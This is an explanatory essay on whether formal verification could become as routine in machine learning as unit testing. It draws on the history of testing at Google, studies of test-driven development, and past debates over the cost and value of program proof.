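# Could formal verification become a routine part of machine learning development?

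## What would it mean for verification to be as routine as unit testing?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification on every input the specification allows. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. A unit test is a few lines of code that run one piece of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Since the early 2000s, unit tests have become part of software engineers' daily work, and Google reports that its engineers commonly run thousands of them in a workday. Formal verification has remained a specialism, used mainly in avionics, chip design, cryptography and research.

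AI systems now write proofs, so it has become a practical question whether machine learning teams could adopt proof as they adopted unit tests. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Whether that extends to machine learning depends on what a team would verify and what counts as routine.

### One small function, checked several ways

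The function clamp(x, lo, hi) forces a number x into the range from lo to hi. Machine learning code uses it often, for instance to keep the brightness of a pixel between 0 and 1. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.clamp*, the version in a widely used library for building neural networks, gives this formula:

clamp(x, lo, hi) = min(max(x, lo), hi)

clamp(5, 0, 3) takes the larger of 5 and 0, which is 5, and then the smaller of 5 and 3, which is 3. A unit test checks this in one line, clamp(5, 0, 3) = 3, and fails if the function returns anything else. According to Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing at Google, every automated test has this basic form. The test takes almost no time to write or run, but it covers only one combination of inputs.

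A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Here the rule could be that the result lies between lo and hi, and the tool might try it on a thousand random triples with lo ≤ hi. These are still only a sample of the possible inputs, so the test can miss a bug. If a faulty version failed at only one of the 2³² values that a 32-bit x can take, a million uniform random draws would have about a 0.02% chance of hitting that value.

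A theorem covers all of them:

for all x, lo and hi with lo ≤ hi: lo ≤ clamp(x, lo, hi) ≤ hi

The proof is short. The result is the smaller of hi and max(x, lo), so it cannot exceed hi. Both hi and max(x, lo) are at least lo, so the result is too.

Several other methods belong to the same family. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) attribute this variety to Rice's theorem, a result in logic which implies that no tool can automatically decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Each tool therefore gives up full automation, some of the range of programs it can handle, or the ability to confirm every correct program. But every tool must be sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true of the program when it runs.

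Type checking takes the least work of these methods. A type checker rejects clamp("five", 0, 3) before the program runs, because "five" is text and the function needs a number.

Static analysis, the automatic examination of code without running it, can go further. Given clamp(x, 0, 3) with x unknown, an analyser that tracks intervals deduces that max(x, 0) is at least 0, and hence that the result lies between 0 and 3. The programmer doesn't have to supply anything, but the analyser can raise false alarms. For example, if it tracks only that lo and hi each lie between 0 and 5, it loses the fact that lo ≤ hi and cannot confirm that the result is at least lo, although it always is.

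Model checking explores every state of a finite model of the system. If a program takes three 8-bit integers as input, there are 256³ combinations, about 17 million, and a computer can try them all. With 32-bit integers there are about 8 × 10²⁸, so model checkers need either a compact way to represent many states at once or a simplified model that someone writes by hand. If they use a simplified model, the guarantee holds for that model, and the real program may differ from it.

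In deductive verification, the programmer attaches a precondition (lo ≤ hi) and a postcondition (lo ≤ result ≤ hi) to the function. A tool turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The tool can verify clamp without further help from the programmer, but programs with loops usually require more. Proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, have the most expressive languages. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small trusted program checks every step. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says a traditional proof can take up to ten times as much work as building the system. For ShardStore, a part of its S3 storage service, its engineers used property-based testing and model checking instead.

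The methods are described here roughly in order of increasing effort, but the number of inputs a method covers and the strength of the claim it checks are separate matters. Type checking covers every input but establishes only that the result is a number. The unit test checks an exact claim about one input. The theorem covers every input, but its claim is looser than it looks.

### A proof is only as good as its specification

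A useless function that ignores x and always returns lo satisfies the theorem, because lo lies between lo and hi whenever lo ≤ hi. A proof assistant would rightly accept the proof. The function also passes the property-based test, which checks the same rule. The unit test fails, because clamp(5, 0, 3) now returns 0 instead of 3.

A second clause, that the result equals x whenever x is already in range, rules out this incorrect implementation, but not one that returns lo for every x outside the range. To define the function completely, the specification has to cover each case. The C++17 standard does so in its chapter *Algorithms library*, where the result is lo if x is less than lo, hi if hi is less than x, and otherwise x, provided that lo is no greater than hi. This specification is about as long as the program, which is common with tiny functions and rarer with big ones. For example, "the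 output is in order and contains the same items" is far shorter than a fast sorting algorithm.

Even so, the C++ committee needed two attempts. Moene (2016) reported that the committee had voted in the wrong draft, which lacked the requirement that lo be no greater than hi and included an unnecessary condition in its description of the result. PyTorch instead allows lo to exceed hi, in which case every element becomes hi. In the forum thread *Strange behaviour with torch.clamp()*, a user showed that an older version, 1.5.0, turned the numbers 1 to 5 into 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 when lo was 2 and hi was 1. A later build gave all ones. The theorem covers only lo ≤ hi, so proving it would not have revealed this difference.

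A theorem about real numbers may also fail to hold for the floating-point numbers a machine uses. Floating-point arithmetic includes NaN ("not a number"), a special value that results from operations such as 0/0 and makes every less-than comparison false. Under the C++ wording, clamp(NaN, 0, 3) falls through to the last case and returns NaN, which is not between 0 and 3. The standard permits floating-point inputs only "if NaN is avoided". Urban and Miné write that a verification tool must openly declare its idealisations, including the use of real numbers in place of floating-point ones.

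AI-generated specifications can omit part of what a program is supposed to do. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 programs for which AI models had generated both a specification and a proof in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. One task was to return a shortest list from a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], an answer of [9] would satisfy it.

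Of the programs that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks, which tested whether the specification was nontrivial, handled known inputs and outputs correctly, and was provably equivalent to a reference specification. Failing a check does not necessarily mean a program is defective, because the equivalence check can fail simply when no proof is found. The check on known inputs and outputs does not have this problem, and it rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs.

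It is not clear that people write specifications any better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with reference specifications that people had written in Lean. The audit found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of the problems, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. The problems involved short functions with English descriptions, so program size does not explain the errors. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications and counts this as progress, since a specification takes far less work to write than a proof. The CLEVER audit suggests that specifications are still easy to get wrong.

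One defence against weak specifications is *mutation*, which means altering a working program on purpose and checking whether the specification rejects the altered version. The benchmark pipeline in *P³* (2026) uses mutation to find specifications that are "underconstrained", meaning that a program with changed behaviour still satisfies them. It uses a language model to look for vacuous specifications, which are trivial or irrelevant to the function. Mutation can expose a missing requirement only if one of the altered programs violates it.

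### Three things a machine learning team could verify

In conventional software the engineers write the instructions that determine what the program does. In machine learning they write a program that produces another one. The usual starting point is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random. The training program runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number L (the *loss*), and computes for each weight w how L would change if w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

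w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program updates the weights this way many thousands of times, and large models have billions of weights. Nobody writes the final values, and nobody can tell how the network will behave by reading the code that produced them. Khlaaf and Ryan write in *Verification of the learned model* that the design of such a system determines how it learns, but not what it will learn.

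So "verifying a machine learning system" can refer to three different objects.

The code that trains and runs the model is ordinary software. Clamp and the routine that computes ∂L/∂w are examples. A team can specify these functions and prove things about them much as it could for any other program. These proofs are useful because errors in supporting code spread. Khlaaf and Ryan cite a case in which a NaN error caused uncontrolled acceleration. But a correct training program can still produce a network that mistakes a stop sign for a billboard.

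Once training has set its weights, a network is a fixed mathematical function, and a tool can try to prove, for example, that its answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given one. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that most formal methods for machine learning addressed trained networks, while training and data preparation were "often neglected".

The deployed system includes the network, input processing, filters, connected tools and the people who use it. Most requirements that users care about, such as driving safely or giving sound advice, apply to this whole system, and many have not yet been stated precisely.

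A proof about one object sometimes carries over to another. Suppose a network outputs a steering angle and hand-written code clamps it to between −30 and 30 degrees. If no NaN reaches the clamp and nothing alters its result afterwards, a proof about the clamp guarantees that the steering command stays in that range whatever the network's weights are, even after retraining. The proof does not show whether the angle is right for a particular bend.

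### When a practice counts as routine

The everyday use of unit tests suggests five criteria, which apply equally well to proofs.

1. Ordinary engineers do it. Bender describes testing at Google as everyone's job: the engineers who build a system write its tests. A practice that waits for a specialist fails this criterion.

2. It runs on every change. O'Reilly's *Continuous Integration* describes the arrangement: team members merge their work frequently, and an automated build with tests checks each merge. O'Hearn (2018), in *Continuous Reasoning*, argued that formal reasoning should likewise keep step with a changing codebase.

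3. It finishes in minutes. Bender reports that Google engineers faced with slow or unreliable test suites found ways round them, and some skipped the tests entirely when submitting changes. A proof that takes all night to check would invite the same treatment.

4. It survives the next change cheaply. Google's ideal is a test that never needs editing unless the requirements change. Proofs have a harder time here. If an engineer rewrites clamp with if-statements in place of min and max, the unit test and the theorem both stand as they were, but the proof may need repair because its steps followed the old code. Retraining a network can change every weight, and a proof about the old weights then has to run again from the start.

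5. Reviewers notice its absence. At Google a second engineer reviews every code change, and Bender considers it perfectly reasonable to block one that arrives without tests.

A practice can meet some of these criteria and miss others. The verification company Galois proved properties of cryptographic code that protects AWS's network traffic, and Dodds, Launchbury and Magill report in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the proofs run again on every change to the code. That meets the second criterion but not the first, since experts design the proofs and AWS's engineers typically cannot repair one that breaks. The arrangement works because most proofs rerun without human help after a change and because, as Dodds and colleagues note, cryptographic code rarely changes once written.

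## How did unit testing become routine in software?

Programmers have always tried out their code by running it on sample data and looking at the result, but they usually did this by hand and kept no record of the check. A unit test saves the check as a small program that anyone can rerun after changing the code. The practice spread over more than a decade, mainly because new tools made it easy and programmers who liked it persuaded their colleagues. Careful studies of whether it worked came late, and their results conflict.

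### From Smalltalk to JUnit

By the mid-1990s Kent Beck, a programmer who worked in the language Smalltalk, had built a simple framework for unit tests. A testing framework is ready-made code that collects a project's tests, runs them and reports which failed, so programmers only have to write the tests. Fowler (2006), in *Xunit*, recalls using Beck's framework on an early project. Programmers wrote the tests in the same Smalltalk environment as the program and ran them after every change. Beck liked each team to build its own copy, which took a couple of hours, so that the team would feel free to adapt it.

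In 1997 Beck and another programmer, Erich Gamma, wrote the first version of JUnit on a flight from Zurich to a conference in Atlanta. JUnit brought the idea to Java, and so to programmers outside the Smalltalk community, who had hardly heard of it. JUnit displayed a bar that turned green if every test passed and red if any failed. Someone who had just rewritten a function like clamp could rerun its tests and know within seconds whether it still gave the expected results.

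Programmers soon wrote versions of JUnit for other languages. Michael Feathers wrote CppUnit for C++, others wrote NUnit for Microsoft's languages, and by 2006 nearly every language had at least one version. Fowler attributes JUnit's success to its small size, which encouraged people to learn it, and to how easily it could be built into other tools. He isn't neutral, since he was one of its first users and contributed to it. But the number of versions is good evidence that demand went well beyond Beck's circle.

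JUnit also spread with Extreme Programming, a method of building software in very short cycles with little design in advance. Without a detailed plan, programmers keep changing existing code and need to find out quickly when a change breaks something. Extreme Programming therefore includes test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test that fails, writes just enough code to make it pass, and repeats this every few minutes. An overview article, *Test-Driven Development*, notes that developers had worked this way in various forms for decades before Extreme Programming made it a core practice.

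Continuous integration, another part of the method, made unit tests more valuable. Nobody had to remember to run them, and each engineer's tests ran against everyone else's changes. Bland (2014), in *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture*, also points out that a continuous integration system without tests can do little more than detect code that fails to compile.

### How Google's engineers took it up

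The tools alone did not change everyone's habits. In 2005, eight years after JUnit came out, Google's engineers still did most of their testing by hand, if they tested at all. Mike Bland joined the company that year and became one of the main campaigners for unit testing. He recalls that colleagues commonly replied, "My code is too hard to test" and "I don't have time to test".

The first prominent success was the Google Web Server, the program that answers Google's search queries. Bland recalls in IT Revolution's *case study automated testing google* that many teams were independently developing search features and adding their code to the server. According to Bender, engineers at one point had to withdraw more than 80% of releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead then required tests with every new change, and the team ran them continuously. Within a year, emergency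 releases fell by half, even though the project was taking in a record number of changes each quarter. The server later had tens of thousands of tests and a new release almost every day.

These figures come from Google and describe one team, with no comparison group. The 80% figure describes a particularly bad moment, and a project is likely to improve after its worst moment whatever its engineers do. It also measures withdrawn releases, whereas the later figure measures emergency releases. Still, if emergency releases halved while the number of changes rose, emergency releases per change fell by more than half. Other teams at Google found the example persuasive.

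A group of volunteers, the Testing Grouplet, spread unit testing to the rest of Google. Its members used the share of working time that the company allowed for side projects, and they had little money and no authority. Four of the many things they tried became well known.

From 2005, new engineers at Google attended an hour-long class on testing during their first days. The instructors presented testing as already standard practice there, although it wasn't. The new engineers joined their teams, wrote tests and questioned colleagues who didn't. Google was growing so fast that within a year or two they outnumbered the engineers hired before the class began.

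In April 2006 the volunteers began posting one-page flyers about testing in the company's toilets, under the name *Testing on the Toilet*. Some engineers objected strongly, which at least got people talking about testing. By the following January the flyers hung in almost 500 stalls worldwide, according to *We Want You to Write More Tests. Yes, You* (Levesque, 2007). The series still runs and now covers other subjects, so Google has renamed it *Tech on the Toilet*. *How Google Uses Bathroom Breaks to Improve Developer Knowledge and Productivity* (Trenk and Tewary, 2024) counts more than 700 episodes.

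A programme called Test Certified set out a series of levels for teams to reach, at first three and later five. At the first level, a team set up continuous integration, began to measure how much of its code the tests ran, and listed its unreliable tests, though it did not have to fix them. At the second, it adopted a written policy that every change must come with tests. A team could complete each level within three months. An internal dashboard showed every team's level, and teams began to compete. By 2015 the programme had helped more than 1,500 projects.

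Teams with difficult code could also get help in person. Between late 2006 and early 2009, Google employed the Test Mercenaries, developers who joined a team for about three months and worked full-time on its testing. Consultants from the software company ThoughtWorks took part for a year and a half, according to *testability and cost of change* (Hammant, 2012). Bland says the results varied by team and were difficult to measure.

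The complaint "I don't have time to test" was partly fair. In 2005 a central service at Google built and ran every test in the company on a fixed set of machines, and engineers waited longer for results as the company grew. Two engineers in the advertising department wrote a smaller system that ran the tests of a single project. It spread widely, but each team had to maintain its own copy. Google's tool builders found a lasting solution by moving builds and tests onto the company's large clusters of machines. In March 2010 they introduced the Test Automation Platform across Google. It identified the tests that each change could affect, ran only those on many machines at once, and returned the results within minutes. Teams set it up by filling in one short web form. After that, Bland reports, nearly every team operated at the third level of Test Certified, which had been the volunteers' goal.

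Nobody can say how much of this was due to the tools and how much to the five years of persuasion before them, since Google used both. The Testing Grouplet considered asking senior management to make testing compulsory but decided against it, because engineers at Google resented orders about how to write code. Teams could therefore choose whether to adopt testing, but those that did often made it compulsory for their members. The Google Web Server team refused untested code even when this frustrated colleagues who wanted to launch a feature, and the second level of Test Certified required a similar rule.

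### Five features that help a practice spread

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that five features help new practices and products spread faster: an advantage over what they replace, compatibility with people's habits and values, simplicity, ease of trial, and visible results. Adoption depends on how potential users perceive these features, so a practice can spread before anyone has measured its benefits.

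Unit testing has a real *advantage* for many projects, but the benefit comes late. Chodorow (2014), in *I will gladly write a test Tuesday for a program today*, describes Google's testing culture with affection and says that a test often took her three times as long to write as the code. Suppose a function takes an hour to write and its test takes three. Google expects engineers to modify a typical piece of code dozens of times. If they modify this function 30 times, the test recovers the time spent writing it once it saves an average of six minutes of checking and debugging per change. If they discard the function after a week, the test probably never recovers that time. Chodorow thinks a culture like Google's would be a mistake for most startups, which need to get a product to market quickly. Much machine learning code also begins as an experiment that may not last.

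The advantage grows with the size of the team. Bender imagines 100 excellent engineers who each write only one bug a month, and together produce five new bugs every working day. Bland similarly argues that a team of two might manage without unit tests, but a team of twenty will have a harder time because the features and the communication between people become more complex.

*Compatibility* was mixed. Tests use the same language and tools as the program, and a team can add them to existing code one function at a time. But older code is often hard to test. If a function opens its own connection to a database, nobody can test it without a database until someone restructures it. Some Google projects had code so poor that testing it was almost impossible. Testing also conflicted with Google's culture. The company had succeeded by hiring very good programmers and trusting them to get things right,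 and many long-serving engineers saw no reason to change.

The first test is very simple, as the one-line check of clamp shows, but maintaining thousands of tests is harder. Bender describes "brittle" tests, which fail after unrelated changes. A frequent cause is the misuse of mock objects, which stand in for parts of a system that a test isn't meant to run. Some Google engineers declared "no more mocks!" after bad experiences with them.

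Unit testing does best on *ease of trial*. One programmer can write a test for one function in an afternoon, without asking permission or changing anything else in the project, and delete it if it doesn't help. A testing framework saves time but isn't necessary.

*Visible results* are hard to get from any preventive practice, because nobody sees the bugs it prevents. Testing frameworks partly solved this by showing a failure moments after the programmer caused it. Teams at Google also connected their continuous integration systems to glowing orbs that changed colour when a test failed. The Testing Grouplet gave teams the orbs as a reward for joining the Test Certified programme.

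Unit testing was therefore easy to try from the start, and its first step was simple. Its two weaknesses were that its benefits came late and that it fit poorly with old code, which closely match the two excuses Bland heard. Google spent most of its effort on these weaknesses. Faster tools reduced the time testing took, and the Mercenaries helped with code that was hard to test.

### Does writing tests first pay?

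Researchers have mostly studied test-driven development, a stricter practice than unit testing in general. The best-known study in industry, *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008), compared each of four teams that used the method, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with a similar team that did not. The two teams in each pair worked on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same higher-level manager, according to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009). None of the teams knew they would be studied, so they had no reason to work more carefully for the researchers' benefit.

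The measure was defect density, the number of defects relative to the amount of code, before release. Kelly, in *study on benefits of tdd*, lists the results for each team, from which the reductions follow:

| Team using test-driven development | Defect density relative to the comparison team | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, drivers | 0.61 | 39% |
| Microsoft, Windows | 0.38 | 62% |
| Microsoft, MSN | 0.24 | 76% |
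| Microsoft, Visual Studio | 0.09 | 91% |

The method also took longer. The IBM team put the extra time at 15 to 20%, although Nagappan and colleagues describe the time figures as subjective.

These large effects come from professional teams working on real products, but nobody assigned the teams to a method at random. A team that chooses a demanding method may already be more careful or more experienced than the team it was compared with, in which case it would have had fewer defects anyway. The range from 39% to 91% suggests that the pairs differed in more than when they wrote their tests. Two of the researchers, Maximilien and Williams, had reported a similar result earlier in *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*. They found about 50% fewer defects than in a comparable IBM system whose developers tested ad hoc, with little effect on productivity. That study also compared one project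 with another, so it has the same limitation.

Later experiments were less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development*, Fucci, Caivano and colleagues (2018) tested whether test-driven development improved software quality or programmers' productivity, and whether participants retained it over five months. They found no statistically significant effect on quality or productivity, though an experiment can be too small to detect a modest effect. Participants who used test-driven development did write significantly more tests, and this was the habit they retained most noticeably.

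Other researchers also describe the evidence as mixed, including Thomson, Holcombe and Simons, who studied nine teams in *What Makes Testing Work*. By 2020 the disagreement had itself become a research topic, as in *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (2020).

Studies of test-driven development are hard to interpret, partly because the method combines several habits. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) separates four of them: whether the test comes before the code, how short each cycle of work is, how regular the cycles are, and how much effort goes into tidying the code. A team that adopts the method changes all four together, so a drop in defects might come from working in small steps rather than from writing the test first. Also, if the comparison group writes tests too, only later or less systematically, a finding of "no difference" is weak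 evidence about whether writing unit tests is better than writing none.

### Evidence or convenience?

The dates make it unlikely that research drove adoption. JUnit appeared in 1997, the Google Web Server team adopted its policy in 2005, and in January 2006 Fowler described a huge change in attitudes to testing. Nagappan and colleagues did not publish their study until 2008, when Google's campaign was well advanced. The experiments that found no significant effect did not reverse the trend.

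Bland says data had little to do with his own conversion to unit testing. His team at the defence company Northrop Grumman had just finished an exhausting push to meet a deadline. He tried unit testing on the next piece of work "for kicks", and the difference convinced him. He thinks most enthusiasts got hooked on the immediate satisfaction of seeing a test pass or catch a mistake.

Personal experience is also evidence, but it is weak. Programmers who enjoy a practice may overestimate how much it helps, and those who tried it and gave up are less likely to write about it. The Google Web Server gave other teams stronger evidence, because they could see a project they knew release more often with fewer emergencies. Many programmers therefore seem to have tried unit testing because it was convenient, and kept using it because of their own experience or that of a nearby team. If formal verification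 spreads in the same way, a first proof that takes little effort and catches a real mistake may persuade more developers than a controlled study would.

### Where unit testing had not reached

In early 2014, seventeen years after JUnit appeared, two serious bugs became known in software that protects internet connections. In both cases, the faulty code had no unit tests that would have caught the mistake.

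Apple's "goto fail" bug affected iPhones, iPads and Mac computers. Part of the code that checks a secure connection performed five steps in order. After each step, the program was supposed to jump to the end of the function only if that step had failed. Someone, perhaps while merging two versions of the code, had duplicated the jump after the fourth step. The copy had no condition attached, so the program always skipped the fifth step. Since no earlier step had failed, the function reported success. An attacker could exploit this to pose as a trusted website. The bug first shipped in September 2012, and Apple fixed it seventeen months later.

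Bland wrote a unit test to show how easily Apple could have caught the bug. He moved the five steps into a separate function and replaced the real operations with stand-ins that could fail on demand. The test has one case in which every step succeeds and five in which a different step fails. With the duplicated line in place, the function reports success even when the fifth step should fail, and the test catches the error. The same sequence of steps appeared six times in one file, which suggested to Bland that the problem was a habit of copying untested code rather than a single slip. Apple's fix deleted the extra line but added no test and left the copies in place.

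The second bug, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL, a free library that a large part of the internet relied on. One computer could send another a short message, state its length, and receive the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If an attacker sent an empty message and claimed it was 64 kilobytes long, the server replied with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in its memory, and kept no record of doing so. The protocol already required computers to discard any message whose stated length was too large, but nobody had written a test for this requirement. Another programmer had reviewed the change that introduced the bug, apparently without insisting on tests. The fix also came without a test, and the OpenSSL project later accepted one that Bland had written.

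Bland already knew what to look for, whereas a programmer who forgets to check a length may also forget to test for it. Other methods could have helped too. A compiler warning about unreachable code might have exposed "goto fail", and the security company Codenomicon found Heartbleed by fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The bugs show that important code could still go without unit tests long after the tools had become free and easy to use, though two bugs aren't enough to tell how many programmers write such tests.

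Bland thinks this happened because nobody had a strong enough reason to insist on testing. He suspects that many companies see time spent on code quality as a threat to their deadlines. Volunteers did much of the work on OpenSSL, and they had neither the time nor the pay to enforce a testing policy. Chodorow wrote in the same year that the "dark corners" of Google's codebase also still contained many old, untested classes.

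## Why has most software been built without proof?

Program proof is much older than JUnit. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces it to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in the late 1940s. In 1969 Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, published a set of logical rules for such proofs. He expected industry to make little use of them before he retired, and it had made little use of them when he left his university post in 1999.

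Proof has had half a century to spread, so something must have held it back. Critics and supporters have suggested that software became reliable enough by other means, that nobody reads program proofs, that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine does, and that proofs cost too much. Cost explains the most, partly because the companies that could pay for a proof often don't bear the losses from bugs.

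### Reliable enough by other means

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) began by observing that errors had not limited how large programs could grow, although in the 1970s it was reasonable to expect that they would. By crude estimates, professional code reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code and took in thousands of updates a year. One analysis had attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only about ten.

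Hoare credited the reliability of software built without proof to habits that programmers shared with other engineers. Managers made designers defend their work before colleagues at each stage and sent back designs that failed to convince. Teams reran large collections of old tests on every new version. Programmers fixed the errors customers ran into. They also over-engineered, for example by checking again for problems that another part of the program should already have caught. Some wrote "software audits", which searched a running system's records for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. These audits could lengthen the average time between crashes from hours to months.

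The success of debugging is the most surprising item on this list, because correcting errors one at a time should achieve little in a system with a vast number of them. Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Programmers fix the vicious ones and live with the rest. If a typical remaining error would appear only once in 5,000 years, and users still find 100 new ones a year, the system contains about 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 errors. Correcting 100 a year, programmers would need 1,000 years to remove a fifth of them, and users would barely notice the difference.

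This argument assumes that people keep using a program in much the same way, but attackers search for inputs that nobody else tries. Heartbleed did no harm in ordinary use because ordinary computers sent the correct length of their messages. Regehr (2012) returned to Hoare's question and named security as a major change since 1996. He knew of no better remedy than full formal verification of security properties. One of his readers also objected to judging reliability by deaths, since software looks much less reliable if one counts lost money and work.

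In 1969, Hoare expected testing to become less effective as programs grew. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) says he got this "spectacularly wrong". He came to think that tests work mainly by testing the programmer. People who make many errors leave the profession, and a count of failed tests helps those who remain resist managers who want to release too early. He wrote that his "basic mistake" was to set up proof in opposition to testing, when each adds to the evidence that a program is correct.

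At Microsoft, where Hoare worked after leaving university, he saw programmers write *assertions* into their code, which are statements of what should be true at a given point. For clamp, one assertion might be that the result is at most hi. Hoare had intended assertions for use in proofs, but Microsoft's programmers used them to catch errors during overnight tests. The effectiveness of testing explains why proof seemed less urgent, but not why so few teams used both.

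### Would anyone read the proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs of programs could never earn the trust that mathematicians give to theorems. In their account, that trust develops after a proof is written. Its author explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Other mathematicians then restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their work, and each step gives them a chance to find a mistake. Even so, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

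A program proof gets none of this attention, because it is long, shallow and dull. De Millo and his colleagues imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer must take the result on faith.

They also doubted that real programs had specifications worth proving. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 rates of pay. Requirements could change daily, and by one estimate user interfaces and error messages made up over half the code of a production system. Finally, they saw no reason to think a proof would carry over to a program that differed by a single line.

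The journal printed replies that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that no "general election" can decide the matter. W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification at George Washington University, compared a verifier with a compiler, the tool that translates a program into machine instructions. Programmers don't read a compiler's output either, but they trust the compiler.

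Maurer also disputed the claim about small changes. A verifier can prove the main part of a program and each of its subroutines separately. When a programmer changes one piece, the proofs of the others still hold as long as the changed piece meets its old specification. He expected the change in the proof to be larger than the change in the program, "but not that much bigger".

The three critics replied that Maurer had confused algorithms with programs. His example was an eleven-line sorting routine, short and interesting enough to think about on a drive home. They doubted that he would give the same thought to a report generator deep inside a company's accounting software. They also pointed out, correctly in 1979, that no objective evidence showed proof to be as effective as even casual testing.

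Since then, proof assistants have made Maurer's comparison with compilers more convincing, because people have to examine only the specification and the small program that checks the proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proving and programming are social activities but see no conflict between this and formal verification. The errors in the CLEVER benchmark show that specifications still need human readers.

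The 1979 paper's claim of the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for real work went too far, because several groups have since verified such systems. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that a colleague complained of "polemical overreach" when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of 46 classic papers. The paper's points about long specifications and constant change have held up better, and both affect how much work a proof takes.

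### A proof about a model

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) raised the philosophical objection that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a computer. The running program is a physical process, and only experience can show what a physical process does. A proof that `clamp` never returns more than `hi` doesn't rule out a faulty chip or a compiler that mistranslates the code. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

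In a letter published under the heading *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of attacking a claim that nobody in the field had made. They also cited work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware, which extends proof towards the machine. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of program proof, had promised certainty, and that a proof about hardware still concerns a description of the hardware. He denied having called verification useless, but complained that people might pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

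After he put it that way, little disagreement remained about substance. Every proof rests on assumptions about the compiler and the chip, which engineers can list, test and sometimes prove. The objection also doesn't explain why proof stayed rare, since programmers adopted tests even though tests don't provide certainty either. But the objection does give a team with a proof a good reason to keep testing, because tests run on the real compiler and chip. This supports Hoare's later view that proof and testing belong together.

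### What a proof costs and who pays for the bugs

A proof is worth its cost when

expected loss from the bugs it removes > cost of writing and maintaining it

An estimate of the benefits of proof should count only the bugs that cheaper methods would have missed. In 1979 Maurer offered, for about $10,000, to prove a two-page cheque-printing program correct, and admitted that this was not cost-effective.

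The best-known figures for a larger system come from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The work took about 20 person-years and produced about 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. At 220 working days a year, 20 person-years is about half a person-day for each line of C.

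At this rate, a component of 10,000 lines would take 5,000 person-days, or nearly 23 person-years. If a person-year costs $200,000, the total cost is about $4.5 million. By Hoare's estimate of one to ten errors per thousand lines, the component would otherwise reach customers with 10 to 100 errors. Even if the proof removed all of them, they would have to cost an average of $45,000 to $450,000 each for the proof to break even, and most would cost nothing.

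This estimate is only a rough guide. About nine of the 20 person-years went into research, tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Excluding that work, the estimate falls to a little over a quarter of a day per line, or about 13 person-years for the component. On the other hand, the seL4 team designed the kernel with proof in mind, which most teams don't do, and the estimate excludes later repairs.

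The work needed to repair a proof after a code change varies widely. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined a few existing ones, designing and writing it took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Changes to features that the rest of the kernel relied on took far more work. Maurer was therefore right about self-contained changes, but his opponents had reason to worry about changes like these.

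The calculation is even less favorable for the producer. Hoare cites a US Department of Commerce report that put the cost of programming errors at tens of billions of dollars a year, most of which fell on users in small, frequent amounts. Suppose the producer of the 10,000-line component bears a tenth of the losses. The average error must then cost society between $450,000 and $4.5 million before the producer gains from a proof. A proof could therefore save society money overall but lose money for the producer, the only company able to buy it. Hoare had noted in 1996 that error rates in other industries fell dramatically once the people who caused the errors had to pay for them.

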